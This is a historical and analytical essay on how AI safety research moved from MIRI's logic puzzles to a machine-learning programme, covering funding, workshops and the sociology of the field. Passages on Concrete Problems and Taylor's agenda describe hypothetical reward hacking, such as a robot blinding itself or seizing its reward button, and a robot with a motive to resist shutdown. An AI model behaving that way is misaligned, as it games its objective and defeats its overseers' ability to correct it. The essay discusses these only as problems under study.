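The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Let *P* be any statement in its language, and let □*P* stand for the statement "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem is:

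If *T* proves (□*P* → *P*), then *T* proves *P*.

The formula in brackets means "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Anyone who relies on *T* believes this about every *P*. But Löb's theorem implies that *T* can prove the formula only for statements it can prove anyway. If *P* is "0 = 1", which *T* can refute, the formula amounts to the claim that *T* never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. If *T* could prove this claim, then by the theorem it could also prove 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

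Suppose a machine, A, reasons in *T* and takes an action only if it has proved the action safe. A is considering whether to build a faster machine, B, that also reasons in *T* and follows the same rule.

1. Building B is an action, so A has to prove that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A cannot check B's actions one by one beforehand, because it wants B to find plans that A has not thought of.
3. A does know that B will take an action only if *T* proves the statement "this action is safe".
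4. To conclude that the action really is safe, A needs the formula □*P* → *P*, with "this action is safe" as *P*, and needs it for every action B might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves that formula only for actions it can already prove safe. A therefore cannot prove it for all possible actions at once, and cannot approve B.

A acts on its own proofs but has no way to approve a machine that reasons exactly as it does. One way out is to give A the extra axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. A can then approve a B that uses only *T*. But B's axioms are weaker than A's, and each later successor would need weaker axioms still. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a design that could approve near-copies of itself indefinitely, like identical tiles across a floor.

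They found technical ways around the obstacle for simple cases, but did not solve it for machines that reason with probabilities, as any real-world machine would have to. Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended the work with a comparison to chess, arguing that somebody who can't say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power is too confused about the game to write a practical program.

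A commenter replied that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules, and asked why the logical model was more likely to matter. Yudkowsky answered that any formal starting point lets researchers say exactly what it fails to do. That is a good reason to expect the work to teach somebody something, but a weak answer to the commenter's other question, whether the effort would do more good elsewhere. Muehlhauser himself expected the easiest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge of machine learning", which would not work by proving theorems about its successors. MIRI was betting that safety would require a different kind of machine. It added a machine-learning agenda in 2016, but some people kept working on the puzzle, and *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) attempts a variant of it.

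The Löbian obstacle also shows how much of a problem can be lost when it is stated precisely. It involves two machines and one set of axioms, but no owner of machine A, no rival about to finish first, and no regulator who could ask to see the proof. The attraction was that a logician could start work without an opinion on any of those things.

### The objection on LessWrong

Wei Dai, whose later criticism of the plan to build Friendly AI appears above, objected to the shift while it was under way. Around the start of September 2013, in the comments on Dai's LessWrong post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Muehlhauser wrote that it looked useful to turn very able young people towards concrete problems in Friendly AI theory, risk strategy and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good). Dai replied that MIRI's workshops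 were all about Friendly AI theory. He thought too few talented people worked on strategy, saw no drawback to getting more of them interested in it, and asked why MIRI did not hold workshops on it.

He was more worried about the mathematics. People who came to work on a puzzle in Friendly AI might end up doing research that made AI more powerful, and if MIRI later decided that the work was dangerous, it would have no way to get everyone to stop.

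Muehlhauser replied that it was simply wrong to say MIRI had made "almost no efforts" on strategy. He wrote strategic analyses himself and interviewed experts, MIRI had paid Shulman for years to do mostly strategic work, and most of its publications were about strategy. He added that technical work would also produce strategic information, such as how hard Friendly AI was and which parts MIRI could safely hand to others. Dai asked what the workshops had taught MIRI. "Very little so far," Muehlhauser answered, since they had only just begun.

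Dai and Muehlhauser also disagreed about why so little strategic work had been published. Dai found it fairly easy to write up his ideas, and readers liked them. Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of those ideas without publishing them, and said he had tried many times to get their unwritten ideas onto paper. Dai called it crazy that so few people might have thought deeply about the arrival of superintelligence, and Muehlhauser said he already agreed. Dai argued that outsiders only needed to improve on what was public, not match what insiders privately knew, and that open debate would also let others check MIRI's reasoning.

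Muehlhauser was right about the facts of 2013. In its review of that year, MIRI counted 12 papers and book chapters on expository and strategic topics, some of the chapters written earlier, along with 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts. But the same review supports Dai on what MIRI could have done. An interview took only a few hours of staff time. MIRI had decided in April not to spend much on expository research, but such research now seemed more valuable for the effort than new strategic research. Many graduate students, though not professors, were asking which questions of strategy they could study, so there was clearly some academic demand, and MIRI planned to publish short project descriptions to meet it.

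### Leaving society to others

MIRI's published plans describe a division of labour. In 2013 it wrote that more strategic research would be highly valuable if done well, and it assigned Shulman to this research for nearly the whole year. In mid-2014 MIRI said it would leave most outreach to FHI, CSER, the new MIT-based Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and a few others. It also planned to finish its pending strategic projects and then leave most strategic research to FHI, "plus CSER and FLI if they hire researchers".

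MIRI had not judged strategic research worthless, since it planned to hand the work to three other groups. The arrangement was fragile, though, because two of them had not yet hired anyone to do it. Strategic research was also only partly about society, since it included forecasts of computing progress and of how fast an AI might improve itself. MIRI named nobody who would draft laws or prepare treaties, so it was unclear who would do the research on institutions that it had hoped for in 2010. Dai's objection was therefore stronger by mid-2014 than when he made it.

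The plans also reflected an older judgement about politics. Hibbard's (2003) *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* accused MIRI's predecessor of ignoring the political process, and quoted its prediction that if anyone got Congress to regulate AI, the resulting rules would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky expressed a similar view ten years later. In the transcript of the October 2013 meeting, which MIRI (2014) also published, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". Having a low opinion of society's competence is different from thinking that society doesn't matter, but both views can lead to the same budget.

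Muehlhauser told the meeting that his own reasons were more varied. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress, but he also expected mathematics to attract exceptionally able people whom he could then interest in strategy. He already had some workshop participants reading a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* together. On LessWrong he had called the chances of a non-profit building Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI "pretty slim". The replies to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* show that people who knew MIRI still disagree about how far it meant to build Friendly AI itself. The answer affects how much of society MIRI's plan could ignore, because a team that only publishes theorems depends on companies and governments to adopt them.

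Steinhardt pointed to the same dependence at the meeting. He argued that designing an AI for safety from the ground up requires the least technical work but much more outreach, because the builders must agree to start that way. With more technical work, they could add safety measures later. MIRI believed in safety from the ground up but was cutting its outreach, which makes sense only if it expected to build the AI itself or could count on others to persuade the builders.

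The others did make progress, and it pushed MIRI further towards technical work. By mid-2014 MIRI had heard that AI researchers were starting to accept that the problem looked important, after outreach by the university groups and Russell's conversations at conferences. These researchers asked what the technical agenda was, and "What could my students and I do about it?" MIRI took this as confirmation of its strategy. Computer science professors would naturally ask for something their students could work on, whereas law professors might have asked for a different agenda.

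Those researchers may not have been asking for theorems about self-trust. In a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural distance perhaps separated MIRI from other researchers more than the difficulty of its arguments did. Steinhardt would start with the harm that badly engineered systems do and the growing reliance on autonomous ones, then ask how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser said he had once drafted such a piece, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited about that framing.

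## How did AI risk become a machine-learning research programme in 2015 and 2016?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks about the future of AI. The conference led to an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 8,000 people signed it, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom but also Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI and publicly opposed alarm about long-term risks. The letter probably drew this range of signatories partly because it was a call for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

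The signatories asked for more than technical research. They called the work "by necessity interdisciplinary" because it involves society as well as AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave examples in the accompanying *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They began with economics, asking which jobs machines would take over and whether a basic income might help people who lost theirs. They then turned to law and ethics. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, they wrote, carmakers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also wanted criteria for comparing AI policies, such as whether anyone could enforce a policy or verify that companies complied with it.

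Computer science came third, under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't still behave badly. Security concerns manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns people's ability to correct a system that is already running. Russell and colleagues illustrated validity with a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Proving that it meets its specification would not help, because the specification is wrong.

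All the headings on economics, law and ethics are in the short-term priorities. The long-term part, about systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, returns to computer science, starting with verification, which includes MIRI's problem of machines that rewrite themselves. A reader could easily conclude that AI would raise social problems in the next few years but mathematical ones in the long run.

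### Where the first grants went

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, responded to the letter by giving $10 million for research. *$11M AI safety research program launched*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and FLI chose 37 of them. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every grant, and the table below sorts them by FLI's published descriptions.

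| Type of work | Grants | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 24 | $3.8 million (57%) | Learning what people value from their behaviour; detecting when a neural network is about to be wrong |
| Law, policy, economics and ethics | 8 | $2.4 million (36%) | Liability for autonomous machines; human control of weapons; taxes in an automated economy |
| Forecasting, strategy and training | 5 | $0.5 million (7%) | Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive; a workshop for 45 AI students |

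Some of these projects could fit more than one row. David Parkes at Harvard received $200,000 to apply mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for self-interested parties, to large numbers of AI systems with different owners. The table counts his project as technical. Michael Wellman at Michigan received the same amount to study how trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets. His project is in the second row because he wanted to help design market rules and regulation.

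More than a third of the grant money went to societal questions, so AI safety was not yet a purely technical programme in 2015. But $1.5 million of that share was a single grant to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. Societal research received only 17 per cent of the money from the other 36 grants.

On 15 January, before the applications came in, CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Musk advised, announced that most of his money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. AI researchers had persuaded Musk that the problem was real by signing the letter, and the plan may have favoured technical research because it was natural to fund the same people to work on it. At least 14 of the 37 grant leaders were among the letter's prominent signatories.

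The technical grants also favoured a different style of work from MIRI's. MIRI received $250,000 for its mathematics, but Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, received $196,650 to study machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supports. He explicitly rejected the reliance on proofs, objecting that proofs about self-modifying machines run into Löb's theorem and depend on idealised assumptions about the world. Percy Liang at Stanford received $255,160, the third-largest project grant, to base the safety of learning systems on assumptions that people can test.

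The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which GiveWell had helped to create, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. Open Philanthropy later believed that the programme had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider safety work and had made such work seem more legitimate and necessary. It was judging its own grant, but its view fits what happened the following year.

### Four government workshops

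In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI, which separated safety from social questions more sharply than FLI had. The Kurzweil Library's *White House to study benefits and risks of AI* (2016) lists the workshops as law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, AI for social good in Washington on 7 June, safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and near-term social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. Academic and non-profit organisations co-hosted all four. The National Economic Council, which advises the president, also co-hosted two, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016).

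CPS-VO's *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop* (2016) told researchers that the Pittsburgh event would focus on "the technical challenges of safety and control". Byron Spice, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, the co-host, said 17 technical experts would discuss how AI researchers could work with people who use AI in particular industries and with specialists in assurance, who check that systems are safe.

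Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to get through roadworks on a rainy night. The organisers recognised that much of the difficulty came from how such a system interacts with its users and surroundings. But those surroundings include legal and commercial decisions about how to mark the roadworks, whether the car may drive itself in heavy rain, and who pays if it hits a worker. Engineers at the Pittsburgh workshop could reasonably leave these questions out because lawyers had discussed similar ones in Seattle five weeks earlier. The same government office ran both events and could combine the two discussions, but it was the engineers' meeting that had "safety" in its title.

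Short-term and long-term topics overlapped in the workshops. In *Transcript*, a podcast for FLI, Ariel Conn (2016) said she had watched all four. Researchers kept insisting that they wanted to discuss only short-term issues, but then described work on control, transparency and bias that seemed to her just as relevant to more advanced AI. The White House report, published in October, recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they might bring. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) calls the result "very promising".

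### What counted as an accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) appeared a week before the Pittsburgh workshop and described what machine-learning researchers could do about safety. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had told MIRI in 2013 that a plain-English description of a problem was enough to get academics working on it, and they now helped to write one. Another, Paul Christiano, was supported by an FLI grant. Amodei also spoke at a technical session in Pittsburgh the day before the public event (Carnegie Mellon University, *Recorded Sessions*, 2016).

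Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system. If accidents come from poor design, an investigator should look at what the designers did, and Amodei and colleagues named three possible causes. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective function. They may know the right objective but be unable to check the system against it often enough, because checking takes too many resources. Or the objective may be right, but the system may do harm because it is still learning or has learned from too little data or the wrong data.

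These three sources of error give rise to five research problems, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
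| Right objective, too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Right objective, faulty learning | Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Right objective, faulty learning | Distributional shift | Clean an office with methods it learned in a factory |

The problems were concrete because researchers could run experiments on them. To study distributional shift, for example, Amodei and colleagues proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and then testing it on noisy or accented speech. Existing systems made many mistakes on such speech and were usually overconfident in their transcriptions. A better system might still make mistakes, but it would report low confidence when it was likely to be wrong, without getting worse at the original task. A graduate student could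 start on this at once, and other researchers could check whether it had worked.

Amodei and colleagues knew they were leaving out other subjects. "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", they wrote in the introduction, before turning to accidents as "another class of problem". Near the end they gave each of the other subjects a line or so. On policy, they asked how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning, and cited four works. They called research on all these topics urgent and promising, and expected it to overlap with their own.

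That line on policy limits its role to responding after machine learning has affected society. Liability rules, inspections and compulsory testing can also prevent accidents by changing how much care designers take. Russell and colleagues had asked about rules of this kind. Amodei and colleagues cited their work, noting that it covered several other topics and discussed accidents more briefly.

The title mattered too. Amodei and colleagues described accidents as one of several ways in which AI affects society. But they also remarked that public discussions often refer to reducing accident risk as "AI safety", and they used that phrase in the title. A reader new to AI safety would have learned from the paper that it consisted of five problems in machine learning, with fairness, deliberate misuse and policy as related subjects. It was reasonable to limit a 2016 research paper to what its authors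 knew. The limits became a problem only when other people took the paper as a description of the whole field.

### The robot and the vase

Amodei and colleagues explained side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room and finds a vase in its path. Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose that the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box. The short path costs 5 points in time and energy and breaks the vase, while a detour around the vase costs 7. The robot compares

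short path: 10 − 5 = 5

detour: 10 − 7 = 3

and breaks the vase. It has no wish to do damage, but its objective gives the vase no value. If the designer subtracts a penalty *p* for breaking it, the short path is worth 5 − *p*, and the robot takes the detour whenever *p* is greater than 2.

This takes care of one vase. The room also has sockets, walls and furniture, and a designer cannot list everything that a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. Suppose the robot loses *q* points for each object that it moves or breaks. The short path affects the box and the vase, the detour affects only the box, and staying still affects nothing:

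short path: 5 − 2*q*

detour: 3 − *q*

staying still: 0

The robot now takes the detour only if *q* is between 2 and 3. If *q* is lower, it breaks the vase, and if *q* is higher, it leaves the box where it is, because moving the box is also a change. A general penalty saves the designer from making a list, but in this room it works only for a narrow range of *q*, which would be different in another room.

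Worse, if the robot loses points for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box. They also considered penalising the robot's power to influence its surroundings. A common measure of this power counts the distinguishable effects an agent can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for just one bit, since the agent can only press it or not. A robot penalised for its influence might even smash the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

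No change in the law would solve these problems, but a designer who solved them all would still not know how large the penalty should be. Suppose the vase belongs to a neighbour, who values it at 20 points, while the robot's owner cares only about speed. The owner would prefer a robot with no penalty, and a manufacturer that wanted her business would sell her one. If a court would make her pay the neighbour 20 points, she would want a penalty of about 20. If the vase is her own and worth 1 point to her, the robot should break it, since 5 − 1 is more than 3. The right value of *p* therefore depends on two facts outside the robot, who owns the vase and who has to pay for it.

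Amodei and colleagues came close to saying this. They wrote that side effects are a proxy for what people really care about, which is negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. Economists usually respond with taxes, liability or property rights, so that the person who decides also bears the cost. Amodei and colleagues suggested building agents that understand the interests of everyone around them and avoid harming those interests, for instance by learning a person's goals while working with them. They added that practical systems were a long way from this. Even a robot that understood everyone perfectly would need a rule for cases where its owner's interests conflict with a neighbour's. Dobbe and Deborah Raji later used real failures to criticise this kind of gap.

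There is a good reason for leaving the neighbour out. A court can make a penalty of 20 worth having, but only if somebody knows how to build a robot that responds to a penalty without freezing or finding a loophole. That technique would be useful under many different laws, so it is reasonable to study it separately, as long as somebody else is working on the law.

### How the paper won over the sceptics

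Amodei explained his motives in August 2016, in the podcast with Conn and Seth Baum, a risk researcher who had also received an FLI grant. He had worked on speech recognition at Baidu and Google, and had seen systems that recognised unaccented American speech almost as well as people did but did terribly with other accents. He also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study the kinds of systems people were already building.

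He described his disagreement with them as tactical. He did not rule out the extreme scenarios, but he placed great importance on what he called the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects that a system has a problem, tests it, finds that it has only part of the problem, and tries again. MIRI's mathematicians could check their proofs, but they had no self-improving machine on which to test whether they were proving the right things.

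This approach removed the main obstacle for researchers who rejected the superintelligence premise. To accept the earlier argument for AI safety, they had to accept a long chain of claims about machines that did not exist. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. Olah's announcement of the paper for Google, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) acknowledged that many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, and said that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning systems.

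Researchers who did fear superintelligence could work on these problems without changing their views. Amodei told Baum that Bostrom's scenarios were roughly what would happen if the same problems occurred in a system more powerful than people. Two researchers could therefore disagree completely about the future and still run the same experiment on reward hacking. This approach was a more successful version of MIRI's hope in 2013 that mathematicians would work on its problems without caring whether they were socially important.

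Amodei said the reception was even better than he had expected. Newspapers ran stories with headlines like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns" and did not mention killer robots. Etzioni told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mostly objected to how vague the subject was, and that they welcomed problems a researcher could write a paper about.

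Amodei was describing the success of his own work only two months after it appeared. Etzioni had already signed FLI's letter in 2015, so the paper did not convert him from opposing safety research to supporting it. More likely, he had always accepted the need to make AI reliable and now saw a version of safety research that he could support without accepting anything else.

Gaining the sceptics' support did not require leaving out law and policy. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want to know who is liable when a photo program insults its users. Baum raised this question in the podcast, pointing out that the programmers had not meant to cause harm and that software of this kind behaves unpredictably almost by design. Amodei saw the same incident as a case of distributional shift. He said the software had seen too few faces that were not white and should have recognised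 that it was looking at something unfamiliar. Baum's question called for legislation, whereas Amodei's diagnosis could be studied by experiment, and *Concrete Problems* was written by and for people who ran experiments.

Baum worried about this division of labour. When he raised social issues as an engineer, his colleagues would tell him that this was nice and that he should get back to work. Amodei replied that research depends on specialisation, and that he did not mind if even a large part of the field left social effects to others, provided enough people were thinking about them. He thought the number had been too low a year earlier but was now rising, and he hoped that interesting results would attract more researchers, as they usually do. Baum doubted that researchers reliably go where they are most needed. His doubt seems especially justified for questions about institutions, which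 do not produce the kind of result that attracts machine-learning researchers.

By July 2017 Amodei had turned his preference into a standard for choosing projects. A blogger's summary, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), reports his view that safety work should be valuable as ordinary machine-learning research, even to people who do not care about long-term risk. His example was an experiment on learning goals from human judgement. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in which the system did better. A second model learned to predict their choices, so the system could request human judgements only when that model was unsure. The method partly addresses scalable oversight, and it is also useful for training systems on tasks for which nobody can write a formula.

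The blogger asked why such work needed altruists if industry also wanted systems that did what people asked. Amodei answered that research on safety and transparency brings some benefit now but more in the long run, so companies will tend to do too little of it. He proposed that more researchers take an interest, though an economist might respond to this incentive problem with subsidies or regulation.

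### Would the answers still fit later systems?

Solutions that safety researchers develop for the systems of their own time may be useless for the systems that eventually become dangerous. FLI had funded research on this question in 2015. Owen Cotton-Barratt, at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, did not expect superintelligent systems to have the same architecture as current ones, and he saw this as a possible reason to concentrate on building long-term research capacity. But he also saw two reasons for near-term work. People are better at answering questions that are close at hand, and work on near-term problems has to start now, while later researchers can still take up the long-term ones.

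Over the next few years, critics of the machine-learning approach compared it to planning for street safety in the 1890s. Horse manure was a serious threat to public health, so a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Cars then eliminated that problem but brought exhaust fumes and a new kind of collision. If AI changed as much as transport did, work on reward functions could likewise become irrelevant while new dangers appeared. Defenders replied that much of the research concerned what goal to give a system, a question that remains however the system learns. They added that some safety work could carry over to new technology, just as brakes invented for carriages would have been useful on cars.

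Ten years later, the defenders have the stronger argument about architecture. The leading systems still learn by adjusting weights to score well on an objective, and developers use human comparisons like those in Amodei's 2017 example to train chatbots. The problems carried over, but the solutions may not have, since reward hacking and scalable oversight are still open problems.

MIRI tried to avoid this difficulty with a second research agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which it started in 2016 alongside its work on logic. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor, who led the agenda, explained that it assumed that future AI would resemble more powerful versions of existing systems, that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that it was a good idea to build AGI that carries out specific tasks, such as curing cancer. She was not confident that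 all three assumptions were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve attention. Amodei and colleagues looked for problems they could demonstrate in current systems, while Taylor imagined that a current system's scores kept improving and asked what would go wrong.

In one of Taylor's examples, people train a robot to make sandwiches by pressing a reward button. A weak robot learns to make sandwiches, but a sufficiently capable one takes the button and presses it itself. Another robot's actual goal is for there to be a sandwich in the room. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if that only raises its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent. Researchers could not observe this behaviour in the systems of 2016, so Taylor had to reason about it from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial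 and error to earn as much reward as possible.

Taylor worked through one problem in more detail. If a classifier has been trained only on house cats and dogs, its training data doesn't show whether people count a wild cat as a cat, so it should request a label. In an existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning, the system keeps every model that has fitted the data well so far. When a new image arrives, each model gives a probability that it shows a cat. If these probabilities differ by no more than a fixed margin, the system answers. Otherwise it reports that it doesn't know, a human supplies a label, and the system drops the models that have done badly. The system must never give an answer that is off by more than the margin, and it must not request labels too often. For some simple sets of models, it can meet both requirements with high probability. But this guarantee holds only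 if the correct model is in the initial set, which Taylor thought unrealistic because the real world is too complicated to fit in any such set.

She welcomed the variety of approaches because she hoped it would make researchers less likely to miss a key consideration. MIRI's older agenda made no assumptions about what kind of system AGI would be, hers extrapolated from machine learning, and *Concrete Problems* stayed close to experiments. But all three were programmes for improving the machine, so their variety protected against mistakes about architecture much better than against mistakes about institutions.

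Taylor's agenda did address institutions, in the form of technical requirements. She wanted safe systems to need little more computing power than competing ones, presumably because developers would otherwise have a reason to choose the unsafe version. A rule binding every developer would loosen this requirement, since a safe system could then be slower without losing out to unsafe ones. She also hoped that a task-directed AI could prevent global catastrophes, giving researchers more time to build something more ambitious. That would be an enormous exercise of power, and the agenda does not specify who would choose the task.

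## What kept the technical framing in place after 2016?

Many later researchers, donors and companies kept to the scope that Amodei and colleagues chose for *Concrete Problems* in 2016, though nothing obliged them to. There are five common explanations, and each implies evidence that an investigator could look for.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers inherited the belief that the design of the first superintelligent machine decides everything | Safety researchers still believe this and give it as their reason for technical work | People who reject the belief do the same work |
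| Researchers wanted scientific credibility | They say so, or their colleagues respect technical papers more than others | Work on institutions earns them just as much respect |
| Recruits had trained in computing and mathematics | Programmes select for those skills, and people go on doing what they trained for | Many such recruits move into policy |
| Funders' criteria favoured technical work | Most money goes to it, and research changes when the criteria do | The field stays the same when a funder leaves or changes its rules |
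| Technical safety work suited AI companies | Companies pay for safety work that helps their products and drop the rest | Companies keep paying for safety work that costs them sales |

### Old beliefs and academic respect

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) put a standard list of questions to 17 safety experts. The interviewer first asked what human-level AI would look like, meaning a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive work more cheaply than a person. Many experts still described the traditional danger of a machine taking over, although the interviewer found more dissent than expected.

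The idea of an AI takeover survived, but it explains the field's focus on catastrophe much better than its preference for engineering. Someone who fears a takeover could just as well campaign for a treaty, and since 2016 people who dismiss the idea have been able to run the same experiments as those who believe it.

The wish for credibility is better documented. MIRI expected mathematics to attract academics, and Amodei wanted safety projects that ordinary machine-learning researchers would value. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues showed the same concern for their audience in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), the best-known successor to *Concrete Problems*. They explained that they concentrated on experimental machine learning because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers in that field.

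Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can publish in mainstream computer science. Metcalf told the journalist Justin Hendrix that earlier reviewers had advised several contributors to the issue not to name power, or had found their papers too negative about the research community (Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Researchers whose papers were rejected are not neutral witnesses, and reviewers may have had other objections. But if reviewers in computing do react this way, a young researcher would be safer developing a benchmark (a standard test of a model) than writing an essay on who profits from the model.

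### A community and how it reproduces itself

In "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang studied how such preferences pass from person to person. First Monday published the article in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, the special issue that Burrell and Metcalf edited.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community around AI safety, by which they mean a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The groups came together through an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. The community's epistemic culture is the habits its members use to decide what they know, such as whose work they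 trust and where they publish.

The project began in 2022 with a list of grants. Ahmed explained in Overthink's *Episode 101*, a philosophy podcast, that to find out who does AI safety work the team first looked at the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed four "core sites" where the community forms and produces knowledge, which the abstract of a talk at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists as follows:

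- **Web forums and career advice.** Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and debates the future of AI online. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when AI will reach particular abilities. A short forecast favours quick work: if human-level AI is ten years away, a one-year course in machine learning looks more useful than a legal reform that takes twenty.
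- **Research papers.** Authors post much of their work on forums without peer review. Because they feel the matter is urgent, Ahmed told Overthink, they build on one another's results very quickly.
- **Prize competitions.** A sponsor offers money for the best answer to a question. The sponsor thereby also decides which questions are worth answering and what a good answer looks like.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these practices reinforce one another, and that members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in circulation. Some of the people Ahmed describes were hardly members. Computer science professors took Future Fund money to get out of teaching for a semester and thought of it as just another grant. Others told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Both groups could do safety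 research without believing the fast-takeoff argument.

A study of this kind can show how a community recruits and what it rewards, but not what the field would have looked like without those habits, because there is no second field to compare it with. Its findings also depend on where it starts. A study that starts with the grants of an effective altruism fund will find effective altruists, whereas one that started with university robotics departments might have found a looser group with other reasons for doing the same research.

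The four sites also explain the community's cohesion better than they explain its technical character. Forums, forecasts and prizes could also have produced a community focused on treaty law. Metcalf himself complained to Hendrix that non-profits from this community spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, which is a way of influencing institutions.

Burrell said that the issue's contributors helped review one another's papers. That may have improved the arguments, but it probably did not expose them to people sympathetic to the AI safety community. Later writers have nonetheless drawn causal conclusions from the article. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* cites it when describing an epistemic culture that "drives much of today's research" and policy.

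The field lost a donor when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund dissolved. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community had disappeared by 2023, but by 2024 she found the community bigger than ever. The field evidently did not depend on that one donor, though this is a poor test because a larger donor stayed and OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022.

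### Who gets recruited

Most of the people Ahmed's team found in the field had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, with some philosophers among them. *Now What?*, a post by a field-builder (someone who recruits and trains people for the field), gives the usual argument for recruiting more people: "If I can get two other people like me into this field", I have multiplied my impact. The field-builder agrees up to a point, but notes that if everyone recruited, nobody would be left to do the research.

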